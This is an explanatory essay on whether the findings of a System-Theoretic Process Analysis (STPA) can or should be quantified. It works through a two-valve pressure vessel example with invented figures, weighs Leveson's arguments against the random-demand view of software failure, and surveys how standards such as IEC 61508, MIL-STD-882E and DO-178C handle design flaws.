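# Can and should the findings of an STPA hazard analysis be given probabilities?

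## What STPA produces and what a probability would be attached to

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method devised by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers use it to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before the system is built. STPA is based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts, so a system can hurt people even when every component works as specified. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the method as widely used in aviation, defence and the automotive industry, and less so in chemical processing.

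An STPA produces a list of findings, written in ordinary sentences, that describe how things could go wrong but not how likely they are. Leveson holds that a design flaw has no meaningful probability, while other engineers use STPA findings as inputs to calculations that produce numbers. Someone eventually asks for likelihoods, and the analyst has to decide whether to quantify the findings, by what method, and how far to trust the result. This decision arises for relief valves, aircraft brakes, controllers trained on data, and general-purpose AI models.

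### The four steps, on one pressure vessel

Leveson's slides, *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, use the example of a vessel that explodes if its pressure gets too high. The vessel has two relief valves, and valve 2 is there in case valve 1 fails.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook sets out the method, begin with losses, meaning anything the stakeholders refuse to accept, from deaths to a damaged reputation. For this vessel, the obvious losses are injury to people nearby and destruction of the plant. The analyst then derives hazards from the losses. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in some worst-case conditions of the environment. The only hazard that matters here is that the vessel is above its safe pressure. "Valve 1 sticks" is not a hazard, because a hazard describes the whole system and a stuck valve is only a possible cause. A hazard does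 not always lead to a loss. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from the town, the release was still a hazard.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a model of the system as a set of feedback loops. Controllers send commands down, and feedback comes back up. The vessel has two controllers, a human operator and software. To open valve 1, the operator sends a command to the software, which then commands the valve. The operator commands valve 2 directly. The operator's feedback is a pressure reading and an indicator light for each valve.

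Each controller also has a process model, which is its representation of the controlled process's state. In a person this is a mental picture, and in software it may be a variable or two. Accurate feedback keeps the process model up to date. The drawing shows only which commands and signals exist, not whether the valves respond correctly to the commands or whether the signals are accurate.

In the third step, the analyst goes through the commands one at a time, looking for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because of the context in which a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or sustains it for too long or too short a time. Leveson lists five for the operator, such as opening valve 2 too late or closing it while the pressure is still too high, and three for the software. The important one for what follows, put into the handbook's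 format, is *the operator does not open valve 2 when the pressure is too high and valve 1 is shut*. The context makes this unsafe, since leaving valve 2 shut is the right thing to do on nearly every day of the vessel's life.

The last step of STPA is to identify loss scenarios, which set out the causes that would lead to an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from working. Some of Leveson's scenarios for the operator are mundane, such as being distracted by another emergency or misreading a badly laid-out panel, but the key one needs a longer explanation.

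1. The pressure climbs too high, and the operator commands the software to open valve 1.
2. The software sends the open command and, in the same moment, updates its process model to "valve 1 open".
3. Valve 1 sticks. No signal of this reaches the software.
4. The software reports to the operator that valve 1 has opened.
5. The operator therefore leaves valve 2 shut, and the vessel explodes.

Step 2 follows a pattern that Leveson and Thomas describe as common, in which a control algorithm assumes that earlier commands worked, especially when it has no feedback to check. The same kind of flaw appeared in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although the relief valve there stuck open and vented coolant, rather than sticking shut as in this example. Thomas (2014) uses the case in his teaching because the valve's indicator light showed only whether the valve had power, not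 its actual position, and nobody had told the operators this.

Valve 1 fails in the vessel scenario, but the designers expected this to happen now and then and fitted valve 2 as a backup. The reporting rule defeats the backup, and the software follows that rule correctly every time. The rule is therefore a design flaw, meaning a fault in the requirements or the design that is present in every copy of the system and shows whenever its triggering conditions occur. Leveson puts the scenario among those that a fault tree leaves out, but *Causal analysis of a pressure tank* gives a fault tree for nearly the same vessel that does include an operator who does not know to open valve 2.

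Other losses happen without any broken part. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes one, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The legs unfolded on schedule during the descent and shook the footpad sensors, within the design limits. The sensors sent a momentary signal, as required, and the computer shut down the descent engines, as specified, while the lander was still in the air. It hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. The pressure vessel case is easier to quantify, since at least one link in its chain is an ordinary valve with an ordinary failure rate.

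### Two frequencies and one flaw

Leveson's slides contain no figures for the vessel, so this example uses invented ones that keep the arithmetic easy. The pressure rises high enough to need a relief valve 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Each valve has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, meaning it fails to open on one demand in a hundred.

If the valves really do back each other up, the vessel becomes overpressured only when both fail on the same demand:

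0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year

That is once in 100,000 years, assuming that the valves fail independently (no shared corrosion or maintenance crew) and that the operator always tries valve 2 after seeing that valve 1 has stuck.

Now put the reporting flaw in. Whenever valve 1 sticks, the operator receives a false message and does nothing further, so a single failure is enough:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year

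That is once in 1,000 years, a hundred times as often. Valve 2 no longer affects the result, so replacing it with a perfect valve would leave the frequency at 0.001.

The software either updates its process model when it sends the command or it does not, so no vessel of this design falls between the two figures. Unlike valve failures, which scatter across the fleet, the flaw is in every vessel running that software or in none. With a hundred such vessels in service, the owners should expect one overpressure every ten years if the flaw is present and one every thousand years if it is absent.

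### Four things a probability could attach to

The question "What is the probability of this scenario?" could refer to at least four different events, which call for different evidence.

One claim that could be given a probability is that the flaw exists. If the analyst has read the software specification and found the reporting rule in it, the probability is 1, and the sensible response is to change the rule. Often, though, the analyst can't check. The supplier may keep the code secret, or the code may not exist yet, since Leveson and Thomas recommend starting an STPA before the detailed design. At that stage the finding is a warning that a design with this rule would be dangerous, and nobody knows yet whether the final design will have it. In these cases, a probability expresses how confident somebody is that the flaw exists or will exist.

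A probability could also be attached to the occurrence of the triggering conditions. For the vessel, these are a demand for pressure relief together with a stuck valve 1. In the invented figures, this combination occurs 0.001 times a year. Maintenance records and test-bench results are direct evidence of how often such conditions occur, and so is the operational profile, which is the distribution of situations the system meets in use. A vessel that starts up and shuts down every day may have many more pressure surges than one that runs steadily for months. For the Mars lander, the triggering condition was the unfolding of its legs, which was certain to happen on every landing.

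The step from those conditions to the unsafe control action depends on the software and the operator. Given a stuck valve, the software will report "open" every time. The operator's response is less certain. The calculation above assumed that a false message always keeps valve 2 shut, but the operator also has a pressure reading, and some operators would notice that the pressure was not falling as it should. At Three Mile Island, the operators had other indications too but did not act on them for more than two hours. An analyst could estimate the share of operators who would catch the error, perhaps from simulator trials, although Leveson and Thomas deny that human behaviour is random in the way such estimates require.

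The remaining candidate is the probability that the hazard leads to a loss. Overpressure is the hazard, but it may not cause an explosion because the steel may hold, and an explosion may hurt no one because the building may be empty. If one overpressure in ten burst the vessel, the flawed design would explode 0.0001 times a year. STPA deliberately leaves this step out. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method and tell analysts not to argue over whether the good or the bad outcome is more likely. Multiplying by a probability of loss therefore adds a judgment that the STPA did not contain.

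It is easy to estimate the probability of one of these events well and then mistake the result for the probability of another. Thomas asks his audience to imagine a failure-based assessment of the Mars lander, in which three touchdown sensors must all fail together to fool the software, with a likelihood of one in a billion. That might be a fair estimate for the sensors, but it doesn't include the chance that the requirements omitted something, and an omission caused the loss of the real lander.

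### Variation in the world and gaps in knowledge

The four candidates rest on an older distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the world, such as which demand comes next and whether valve 1 sticks on that demand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the software contains the reporting rule. More study reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

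The two can give the same figure. Suppose one analyst has not seen the code and thinks the flaw is as likely to be there as not. Averaging 0.001 and 0.00001 gives about 0.0005 overpressures a year. A second analyst has read the code and knows the flaw is there, but has good evidence that operators catch the false message half the time by looking at the pressure reading. That also gives about 0.0005.

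For a fleet of a hundred vessels, the second analyst should expect an overpressure roughly every twenty years. The first should expect one either every ten years or every thousand, without knowing which. Reading the code would let the first analyst replace 0.0005 with one of the two original frequencies. It would not help the second analyst, who needs a position sensor on valve 1 or a different rule in the software.

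In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed. The valve's figure of one failure in a hundred demands describes variation, but if it comes from a few hundred tests, the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower, and that doubt is epistemic. More testing would reduce it in a routine way. It is harder to say whether doubt about a flaw can be reduced in a comparable way, and much of the dispute over quantifying STPA depends on the answer.

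### Why analysts want numbers, and where they get them

The most obvious reason to give findings probabilities is to rank them, since a project can't fix everything at once. Leveson and Thomas offer a way to rank findings without likelihoods. Every finding traces back to a loss, so the analyst can order the findings by how bad their losses are. This separates a finding about injuries from one about delays, but it doesn't help much with the vessel, where all eight unsafe control actions lead to the same explosion.

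Numbers also help in comparing designs. Suppose the owner of the flawed vessel can afford either a valve 1 that is ten times as reliable or a sensor that gives the software the valve's actual position. With the invented figures, the better valve reduces the frequency from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year. The sensor, if it works, restores the backup and reduces the frequency to 0.00001 a year. The ratio between the options matters more than the absolute values, and it can stay accurate despite a fair amount of error in the inputs (the demand rate, for example, cancels out).

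Acceptance criteria leave less room for error. Leveson and Thomas cite a requirement from ARP 4761, a guideline for safety assessment in civil aviation, that an aircraft lose all wheel braking on landing or on a rejected take-off less than five times in ten million flights. They doubt that anyone can show such a requirement is met when software controls the brakes. In the vessel example, if the limit is one overpressure in 10,000 years, the design meets it comfortably unless the software has the flaw, in which case it exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the flaw is present, which can't be determined from valve statistics. Leveson prefers to define risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, without using probability.

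Analysts who want a likelihood mostly use one of three tools. One is the risk matrix, a table that rates a risk by its categories of severity and likelihood. The analyst places each finding in a cell, so a likelihood category such as "remote" or "occasional" is enough when there is no numerical estimate.

A fault tree is a logic diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as the explosion, down to the combinations of basic events that cause it. If the analyst has a probability for each basic event, they can calculate the probability of the explosion. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) counts the technique among the most important in probabilistic risk assessment, and Jahanian's *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) still describes it as well established and widely used.

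A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, such as "flaw present", "valve 1 stuck" and "valve 2 opened". Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. When the analyst gets evidence, such as a test in which the software correctly reports a stuck valve, they enter it and recalculate the probabilities across the graph.

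## Deciding whether a design flaw can have a probability

Risk matrices, fault trees and Bayesian networks all need a likelihood as an input, so anyone who applies them to the reporting flaw in the pressure vessel has to supply one. Someone who objects to this may think that no such probability exists, that it exists but nobody can estimate it, or that somebody could estimate it but the number would do more harm than good, for example by persuading a manager to leave the flaw in place.

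These three objections call for different responses. If no probability exists, more data won't help, and the analyst should reject all three tools. If the probability is hard to estimate, better records or more testing might solve the problem, and the answer could differ from one finding to the next. If the concern is that the number could do harm, much depends on who will use it and for what.

### What Leveson claims in each text

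Leveson makes all three claims, sometimes within a few lines. Her chapter *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), describes a real accident much like the vessel's. In an Air Force system, the indicator lights showed that power had reached a relief valve, not that the valve had moved. An extensive risk assessment had correctly given a low probability to both relief valves failing together, but had ignored the wiring. Leveson writes that the probability of the wiring error "was not quantifiable", which is most naturally a claim about estimation. She adds that anyone who had found the error should have removed it, not assigned it a probability. She also warns that overconfidence in such assessments can leave design errors uncorrected, which is a claim about harm.

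She does not argue in that chapter that the probability does not exist. She writes that the "true probability density function" for failure of an offshore oil platform's deck might reflect a poor design, which only makes sense if design errors affect real probabilities.

Leveson's main complaint in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) is also about estimation. She calls likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy", but treats part of the difficulty as temporary. Early in a project there is no detailed design to judge, and she expects evaluations to improve as the design settles and test results come in.

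Leveson comes closest to saying that a design flaw has no probability in her 2024 slides for workshop attendees, where she lists design errors and software among the things "for which there are no probabilities". The slide is too short to show whether she means that no such probabilities exist or that nobody has any to offer. On the same slide, she asks whether a bad number is worse than none and says that people are terrible at estimating risk.

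In her 2026 paper, Leveson defines risk without probability, so the question of whether a design flaw has one does not arise. She also makes a version of the harm claim, arguing that when engineers assess safety after finishing the design, changes are so expensive that they tend to use the assessment to show that the design is acceptable.

Together, these texts give much more support to the claim that nobody can estimate the probability of a design flaw than to the claim that it doesn't have one.

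### Her arguments, as premises and conclusions

One of Leveson's arguments is that software has no failure rate, because failure rates describe random breakdown and software doesn't break down randomly. A valve has a failure rate because its parts wear and break unpredictably. Software doesn't wear out, and a program given the same inputs and internal state does the same thing every time. In the 2026 paper, Leveson writes that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. This is her only argument that, if sound, would show that the probability doesn't exist.

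Leveson also argues that most software-related losses come from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. Tests and coding standards mostly check whether the software meets its requirements, so a program can pass every test, have an excellent reliability figure and still cause an accident. The 2026 paper supports "most" by citing her own 2012 book and a 1992 paper by Robyn Lutz, which is weak evidence for a claim about systems built today. But her conclusion only requires that flawed requirements cause some serious losses, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

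Leveson also argues that old records can't supply the likelihood of future accidents. Frequencies come from past use, but people usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer acceptable. The new system will therefore differ from the old ones, often by containing far more software. Even if a design stays the same, its use and environment will change, and she holds that systems migrate toward higher risk over time.

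Those premises are plausible, but they apply to hardware as well. If the owner moves valve 1 to a vessel with a more corrosive fluid, the old figure of one failure in a hundred demands is no longer trustworthy. An engineer would respond by testing the valve again or widening the range of uncertainty, not by concluding that valve failures have no probability. So history and drift are reasons to doubt an estimate, perhaps stronger ones for software than for valves, but they don't make design flaws different in kind from hardware failures.

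Leveson also argues that adding up the frequencies of the known scenarios gives the frequency of the accident only if the list is complete. She concedes in her slides that there are always unknown unknowns, even with STPA, so the total is likely to be too low by an unknown amount. In her 2012 book, she adds that analysts often multiply probabilities as if failures were independent, when one shared cause, such as a tight budget, can produce several at once. This also makes the result too small.

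The argument about totals seems right, but it undermines some uses of a total more than others. Suppose the vessel's owner has a limit of 0.0001 overpressures a year, and the known scenarios add up to 0.002. If those estimates are sound, the vessel exceeds the limit, because missing scenarios can only make the total larger. If the known scenarios add up to 0.00005, the owner can't conclude that the vessel meets the limit. If the analyst only wants to know which of two listed scenarios is more frequent, the missing ones make no difference.

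### A fixed program facing random demands

The main reply to the wear-out argument is that, although software is deterministic, the situations it encounters are random. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) calls this the most common justification for treating software failures as random, citing Eckhardt and Lee, Laprie, and Littlewood and Miller.

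The reply works as follows. Take one program and leave it unchanged. Now consider every demand that could reach it, where a "demand" includes everything relevant about the situation, such as the pressure, the state of the valves and the commands already sent. Because the program is deterministic, it either handles a given demand safely or it doesn't. The demands it mishandles form regions that Finelli, another researcher the committee cites, called "error crystals". The program stays the same, but nobody can foresee which demand will come next. The operational profile gives the probability of each one. Adding up the probabilities of all the mishandled demands gives the probability of failure on demand (pfd):

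pfd = the sum of Q(x) over every mishandled demand x

Here Q(x) is the probability that the next demand is x. The formula contains nothing about wear.

In the invented figures for the vessel, the software goes wrong only when valve 1 sticks, which happens on one demand in a hundred. Software with the reporting rule therefore has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If another plant installs an exact copy of this software on a vessel whose valve 1 sticks on one demand in ten, the probability there is 0.1. The probability therefore depends on both the program and the profile. Leveson treats drift in use as a reason to distrust likelihoods, but drift is a change in the profile, and the formula can express its effect.

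The National Research Council committee also mentions a stricter view, that software either works or doesn't, so its reliability must be zero or one. This is a reasonable view of whether the vessel's code contains the reporting rule, but a poor answer to how often a vessel with that rule will meet a stuck valve. Some of the disagreement over whether software "fails" probably comes from people answering different questions.

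So the wear-out argument fails, and a design flaw can have a probability. It is still an open question whether anyone can find out what that probability is. The obvious method is to draw test demands at random from the operational profile and count the failures. But if safety software fails a test, the developers correct it and restart the testing, so the version that goes into service should have a record of no failures. The testers then have to work out what a run of successes implies about the probability of failure.

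If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, software would pass all 299 of 299 tests only about 5% of the time, so 299 tests without a failure are decent evidence that p is below 0.01. Getting the same confidence that p is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Bertolino and Strigini, whose method the committee mentions, use failure-free tests to estimate both the program's probability of failure and the probability that it is correct.

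Running thirty thousand simulated demands may be feasible, but the strictest requirements would take far too much testing. Rushby's *What Is S/W Assurance?* gives the example of flight control, where the probability of failure may have to be below one in a billion per hour. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. If testing is the only evidence, Leveson is right that nobody can estimate a probability that small. Her claim is much less convincing for a relief system that needs to work 99 times in 100.

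### When the specification is wrong

Both the formula and the tests require somebody to decide which demands the software mishandles. Testers usually decide by comparing what the software does with its specification. If the vessel's reporting rule is itself part of the specification, this comparison will not count following the rule as a mistake.

Suppose a tester simulates a stuck valve, sends the command, sees the report the specification calls for and records a pass. The software passes all 299 tests, and would pass 30,000. Its probability of failure is zero if failure means departing from the specification, but still 0.01 if failure means giving the operator a false message when the pressure is too high.

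In *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, a study of software failures in nuclear plants and other industries, Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006) describe both parts of this problem. They write that testing can't reveal some errors if the requirements are incorrect. They also warn that someone who defines a program's function narrowly may conclude that the program never fails, because it always performs that function. Their solution is to count any deviation from expected behaviour as a failure.

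This only helps if somebody expected the right behaviour, which an STPA can help to define. The unsafe control action for the vessel is that the operator leaves valve 2 shut when the pressure is too high and valve 1 is shut. A tester can use this as the definition of failure because it doesn't depend on the software specification. With a simulation of the whole vessel, the tester could instead count every run in which the pressure stays over the limit, whatever the cause. Under either definition, about one test in a hundred will count as a failure, assuming the operator believes the message. So the random-demands reply still works for a requirements flaw, but only if "failure" means a step toward the hazard rather than a departure from the specification.

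A harder problem is that a flaw in the requirements may come with a matching gap in the tests. Whoever wrote the reporting rule presumably assumed that valve 1 opens on command. If the same people draw up the operational profile, they may leave out stuck valves, and then even a tester with the right definition of failure will never see this failure. One remedy is to take the demands from a separate analysis. Researchers did this for a control system at a test reactor in Idaho, in work documented by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They used accident scenarios from a probabilistic risk assessment, and their model of the reactor also included the effects of sensor failures. Even so, a risk assessment contains only scenarios that somebody has already thought of.

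The analyst is therefore better able to estimate a probability for a flaw on the STPA list than for one nobody has found. For a listed flaw, the analyst knows the trigger and the bad outcome, and can look for data on how often the trigger occurs. An undiscovered flaw also has a probability, since some fraction of future demands will set it off, but nobody knows which demands to count. Leveson's doubts about estimation are strongest for undiscovered flaws.

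For known flaws, Leveson argues instead that people who know enough to measure a flaw should fix it. This is good advice if the fix is quick. But suppose a hundred vessels already run the flawed software, and the supplier needs two years to deliver a correction. At 0.001 overpressures a year for each vessel, the owner should expect 0.2 overpressures across the fleet over those two years. The owner can use that figure to decide whether to shut the vessels down or station someone at the pressure gauge. A complacent owner could also use it to justify cancelling the correction, so the harm Leveson worries about is real, but it comes from a particular use of the number.

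### Comparing likelihoods and defining risk without them

Leveson herself makes judgments of likelihood in the 2019 paper. She reports that when her team applied STPA to the Black Hawk helicopter, it found "realistic and relatively likely" scenarios for failures that the official risk assessment had dismissed as improbable. She also keeps the likelihood axis of the risk matrix and proposes basing it on the strength of the controls. In the 2024 slides, however, she writes that analysts "cannot just add quantification to STPA scenarios" and suggests using something other than likelihood.

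These positions are partly compatible. Calling one scenario more likely than another doesn't require a number, and the word "just" may leave room for a more careful procedure. But it's hard to compare scenarios by likelihood while denying that likelihood applies at all. Apostolakis, whom the National Research Council committee quotes, takes "more likely" as the basic idea and treats probability as a numerical expression of it. If one design scenario can be more likely than another, the remaining disagreement is about how precisely anyone can measure that likelihood.

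The 2026 paper avoids this difficulty by changing the definition of risk. Leveson defines it by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints on the system's behaviour. For the vessel, the constraint is that the pressure must stay below the safe limit, and the controls include the valves, the operator and the feedback about valve 1. An analyst can see from the control structure, without any valve statistics, that the reporting flaw defeats the backup.

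The definition is less helpful when exposure varies. Two vessels might have identical valves, software and operators, but one has a pressure surge every day and the other has one every ten years. Their controls seem equally powerful, so on a plain reading their risks are equal, yet a surge will coincide with a stuck valve about 3,650 times as often in the first vessel. Leveson could answer that designers can control the surges too, and that the first vessel lacks a control that the second has. That seems fair, but an assessor has to know how often surges happen to judge how well the owner controls them, so assessing the controls still involves a frequency.

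### The 1997 committee and Leveson's dissent

The National Research Council set up its committee in December 1994 at the request of the US nuclear regulator, because the regulator and the industry couldn't agree on how to introduce digital controls safely. Douglas Chapin of MPR Associates chaired the committee, for which the Council lists 14 members. They included Leveson, then at the University of Washington, and Joanne Bechta Dugan of the University of Virginia, who had worked on extending fault trees to fault-tolerant computers.

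The committee acknowledged disagreement about whether the probability of software failure can be assessed accurately, and even about whether software fails randomly. It still agreed that risk assessments could use such a probability to find the relative influence of digital failures on the whole system. It concluded that including software failures was better than ignoring them.

The National Research Council went further in a separate conclusion, saying that assigning failure probabilities to software is not substantially different from assigning them to many other rare events, and that random testing and expert judgment can provide bounded estimates. In a footnote, it records that Leveson did not concur, but does not give her reasons. The conclusion that including software is better than ignoring it has no such footnote. That is only weak evidence that she agreed with it, but her recorded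 dissent is about whether estimating software failure is like estimating other rare events, not about whether software belongs in the assessment.

Practice at the time gives Leveson some support. A General Electric representative told the committee that the company's reactor assessment relied on quality assurance to deal with software failures and did not include them explicitly. Westinghouse, for its AP600 reactor, used a figure of 1.1 failures in 100,000 demands for any particular software module. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 270,000 tests without a failure. The committee had some field data, including a study of fault-tolerant digital control systems with nine multiple-channel failures attributed to software in 90 system-years. But it cautioned that a programmable device's software failure probability may be unique to each application, which is close to her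 argument about history.

Estimating the probability of software failure was still not routine in 2013. Chu, Yue and colleagues (2013) were exploring how to include such failures in reliability models for nuclear plants. In a discussion documented by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, members of a subcommittee were sceptical about one proposed method, which would have used expert opinion to convert the density of faults in software into a failure rate.

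An analyst who shares those doubts still has to assume some probability of software failure. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, leaving software out of a fault tree is equivalent to assuming that it never fails. For the vessel, this gives 0.00001 overpressures a year. The committee also described the opposite assumption, giving software failure a probability of one and designing the system to survive it. For the vessel, this means assuming that valve 1's report is false whenever the valve sticks, which gives 0.001 overpressures a year. The owner could then add a position sensor wired directly to the operator's panel, bypassing the software. If the sensor works and the operator responds to it, the figure returns to 0.00001 even with the flaw still in the code, without anyone having to estimate the probability that the software is wrong.

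## Finding out whether a standard or regulator asks for a number

Many safety standards already specify how to handle design flaws, so an analyst working under one may not have to decide whether a design flaw can have a probability. Under these standards, engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures, such as a valve sticking, and compare it with a numerical target. For design flaws, they follow required development and checking practices instead of calculating a rate, and more of these practices are required as the possible harm gets worse.

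These standards call a failure that comes from a design flaw a systematic failure. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2021), a proposal from the trade body of the US nuclear industry, defines a systematic failure as one that has a deterministic link to its cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate. The pressure vessel's reporting rule fits this definition.

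### Rates for hardware and rigour for design

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only on demand, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level lowers the range by a factor of ten. Engineers calculate this probability from random hardware failures. Software gets a systematic capability rating, also from one to four, which NEI describes as a measure of confidence. Developers achieve this rating largely by using techniques that the standard recommends more strongly at each higher level.

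With the invented figures, the vessel's two valves fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, which is in the SIL 3 range. With the reporting flaw, the true figure is 0.01, which is in the SIL 1 range. The hardware calculation gives 0.0001 with or without the flaw, because a flawed reporting rule is not a hardware failure. Catching the flaw depends on the people who write and review the safety requirements.

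STPA can help them without producing a probability. IEC 61508 requires engineers to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system. *Risk Informed Design* (Gibson, 2022) describes how the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) uses STPA for this. For the vessel, the finding would become a requirement that the software report valve 1 as open only when a position sensor confirms it.

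Under ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. They rate how severe the harm could be, how easily the driver could avoid it, and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. The last rating, called exposure, describes the context of an unsafe control action, not how likely the malfunction is. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per hundred million hours. The standard sets no such target for software, but it calls for more demanding methods at the higher levels.

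MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, comes closer to Leveson's position. Engineers rank most hazards by severity and probability, but the Department considers the failure probability of a single software function difficult to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers instead classify software by how much control it has. The most demanding category is autonomous software, which controls hazardous hardware and leaves no time for anyone to intervene. The least demanding covers functions with no effect on safety.

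Engineers combine the control category with the severity to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 4, safety-specific testing is enough. The vessel's software gives an operator information that calls for immediate action, so it would probably count as semi-autonomous. Since an explosion could kill people, the software's index would be 1. If the developers then leave some of the required work undone, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and it does so without estimating how often the software will go wrong.

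The Department issued revision E in 2012 and amended it with Change 1 in September 2023. An analyst should check which revision the contract names and whether a newer one has come out.

### One in a billion, and the puzzle behind it

Civil aviation has the best-known number. US regulations sort an aircraft's failure conditions into five categories and require more severe conditions to be rarer. A catastrophic condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable". *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that official guidance lets engineers use a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour to help judge whether a condition meets this requirement. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

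Rushby gives a derivation of the figure. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, there are 100 conditions to share the risk. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of about

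1 / (10,000,000 × 100) = one in a billion per hour

Another derivation starts from the accident record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Systems failures caused a tenth of those accidents, and dividing that tenth among 100 conditions gives the same answer.

The figure applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as losing all wheel braking. An STPA may produce a dozen loss scenarios that lead to this one condition, and their combined probability has to stay within the figure. If an analyst allowed each scenario a probability of one in a billion, the total would be twelve times the limit.

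For software, the severity of the failure condition determines a level from A, the most demanding, to E. The industry guidelines, DO-178C, set objectives for each level, such as tracing requirements through to code and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. The slides by Rushby, in *Explaining Software Certification*, put the number of objectives beside the failure rates that the aircraft's designers are aiming for:

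| Software level | Objectives | Target rate of the failure condition, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | one in a billion |
| B | 69 | one in ten million |
| C | 62 | one in 100,000 |
| D | 26 | one in 1,000 |

Moving from level B to level A in DO-178C adds two objectives and requires more of the checking to be independent of the developers, while the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of a hundred. But the objectives concern correctness, that is, whether the code does what its requirements specify. Rushby calls this a conundrum because the guidelines don't explain how more evidence of correctness makes failures rarer by any particular amount. DO-178C also doesn't let a safety assessor give software a failure rate of one in a billion in a fault tree on the grounds that it was developed to level A.

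Rushby favours an answer that he credits to Bertolino and Strigini and to Littlewood. They hold that extra assurance raises our confidence that the software has no dangerous flaw. An assessor can express that confidence as a probability, which is a degree of belief about the software rather than a count of its failures.

### What rigour does about flawed requirements

Leveson's argument about requirements also applies to these levels, because more rigour does not correct a flawed requirement. Developers working to the highest level would still implement the vessel's flawed reporting rule faithfully and document it thoroughly.

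Rushby's account of aviation supports much of this. He reports that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. His example is an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines flamed out because some tanks were critically low on fuel, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam. The aircraft had two fuel control computers, each with internal checks and a backup. The selection logic gave control to the computer it ranked healthiest, which could not send commands. The backups stayed off because the two computers had not both reported failure. As on the vessel, a rule kept available spare equipment out of use.

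The reply to Leveson is that aviation's approach seems to work. When Rushby wrote, no one had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. Software had also made possible the terrain warning systems that largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Those crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

This is good evidence that certified software can be very safe, but weaker evidence that the levels are the reason. Rushby also credits experienced companies, slow changes in design and careful accident investigation. He counts one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents involving software, and thinks the failure rate of recent software may be one in ten million hours or worse, a hundred times the target. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Before each crash,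 flight control software working as its designers had specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

So Leveson seems right about requirements, but the absence of programming errors from Rushby's list suggests that rigour does remove those. Rigour can also include work on the requirements themselves. Under MIL-STD-882E, the work at the three most demanding indices includes a safety analysis of the requirements, which an analyst could do with STPA.

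Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for hazards that arise without a fault. It covers situations the specification missed, sensors or algorithms that aren't good enough for the conditions, and foreseeable misuse by the driver. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, reduce the risk from the hazardous scenarios they know about, and then gather evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. An annex includes STPA as one way to do the analysis.

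They also have to set an acceptance criterion, which may be qualitative or quantitative, and validation targets, such as a number of hours to drive without hazardous behaviour. Of these engineering standards, ISO 21448 comes closest to requiring a number for design flaws. But the number is for how often the vehicle behaves hazardously in use, and an engineer can meet the target without giving any individual flaw a probability.

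### STPA and the US nuclear regulator

Nuclear plants have several redundant protection channels, but a flaw in software that all the channels share could disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Under a policy dating from 1993, an applicant to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not need to estimate the probability of such a software failure. Instead, the applicant assumes that it happens and analyses whether the plant would cope. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function.

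NRC staff later wrote that this policy did not allow the use of risk information to decide whether a plant needs the diverse backup. The Commission revised the policy in 2023. Applicants must still analyse each postulated common-cause failure, but they may now use best-estimate methods (realistic calculations of how the plant would respond), a risk-informed approach, or both.

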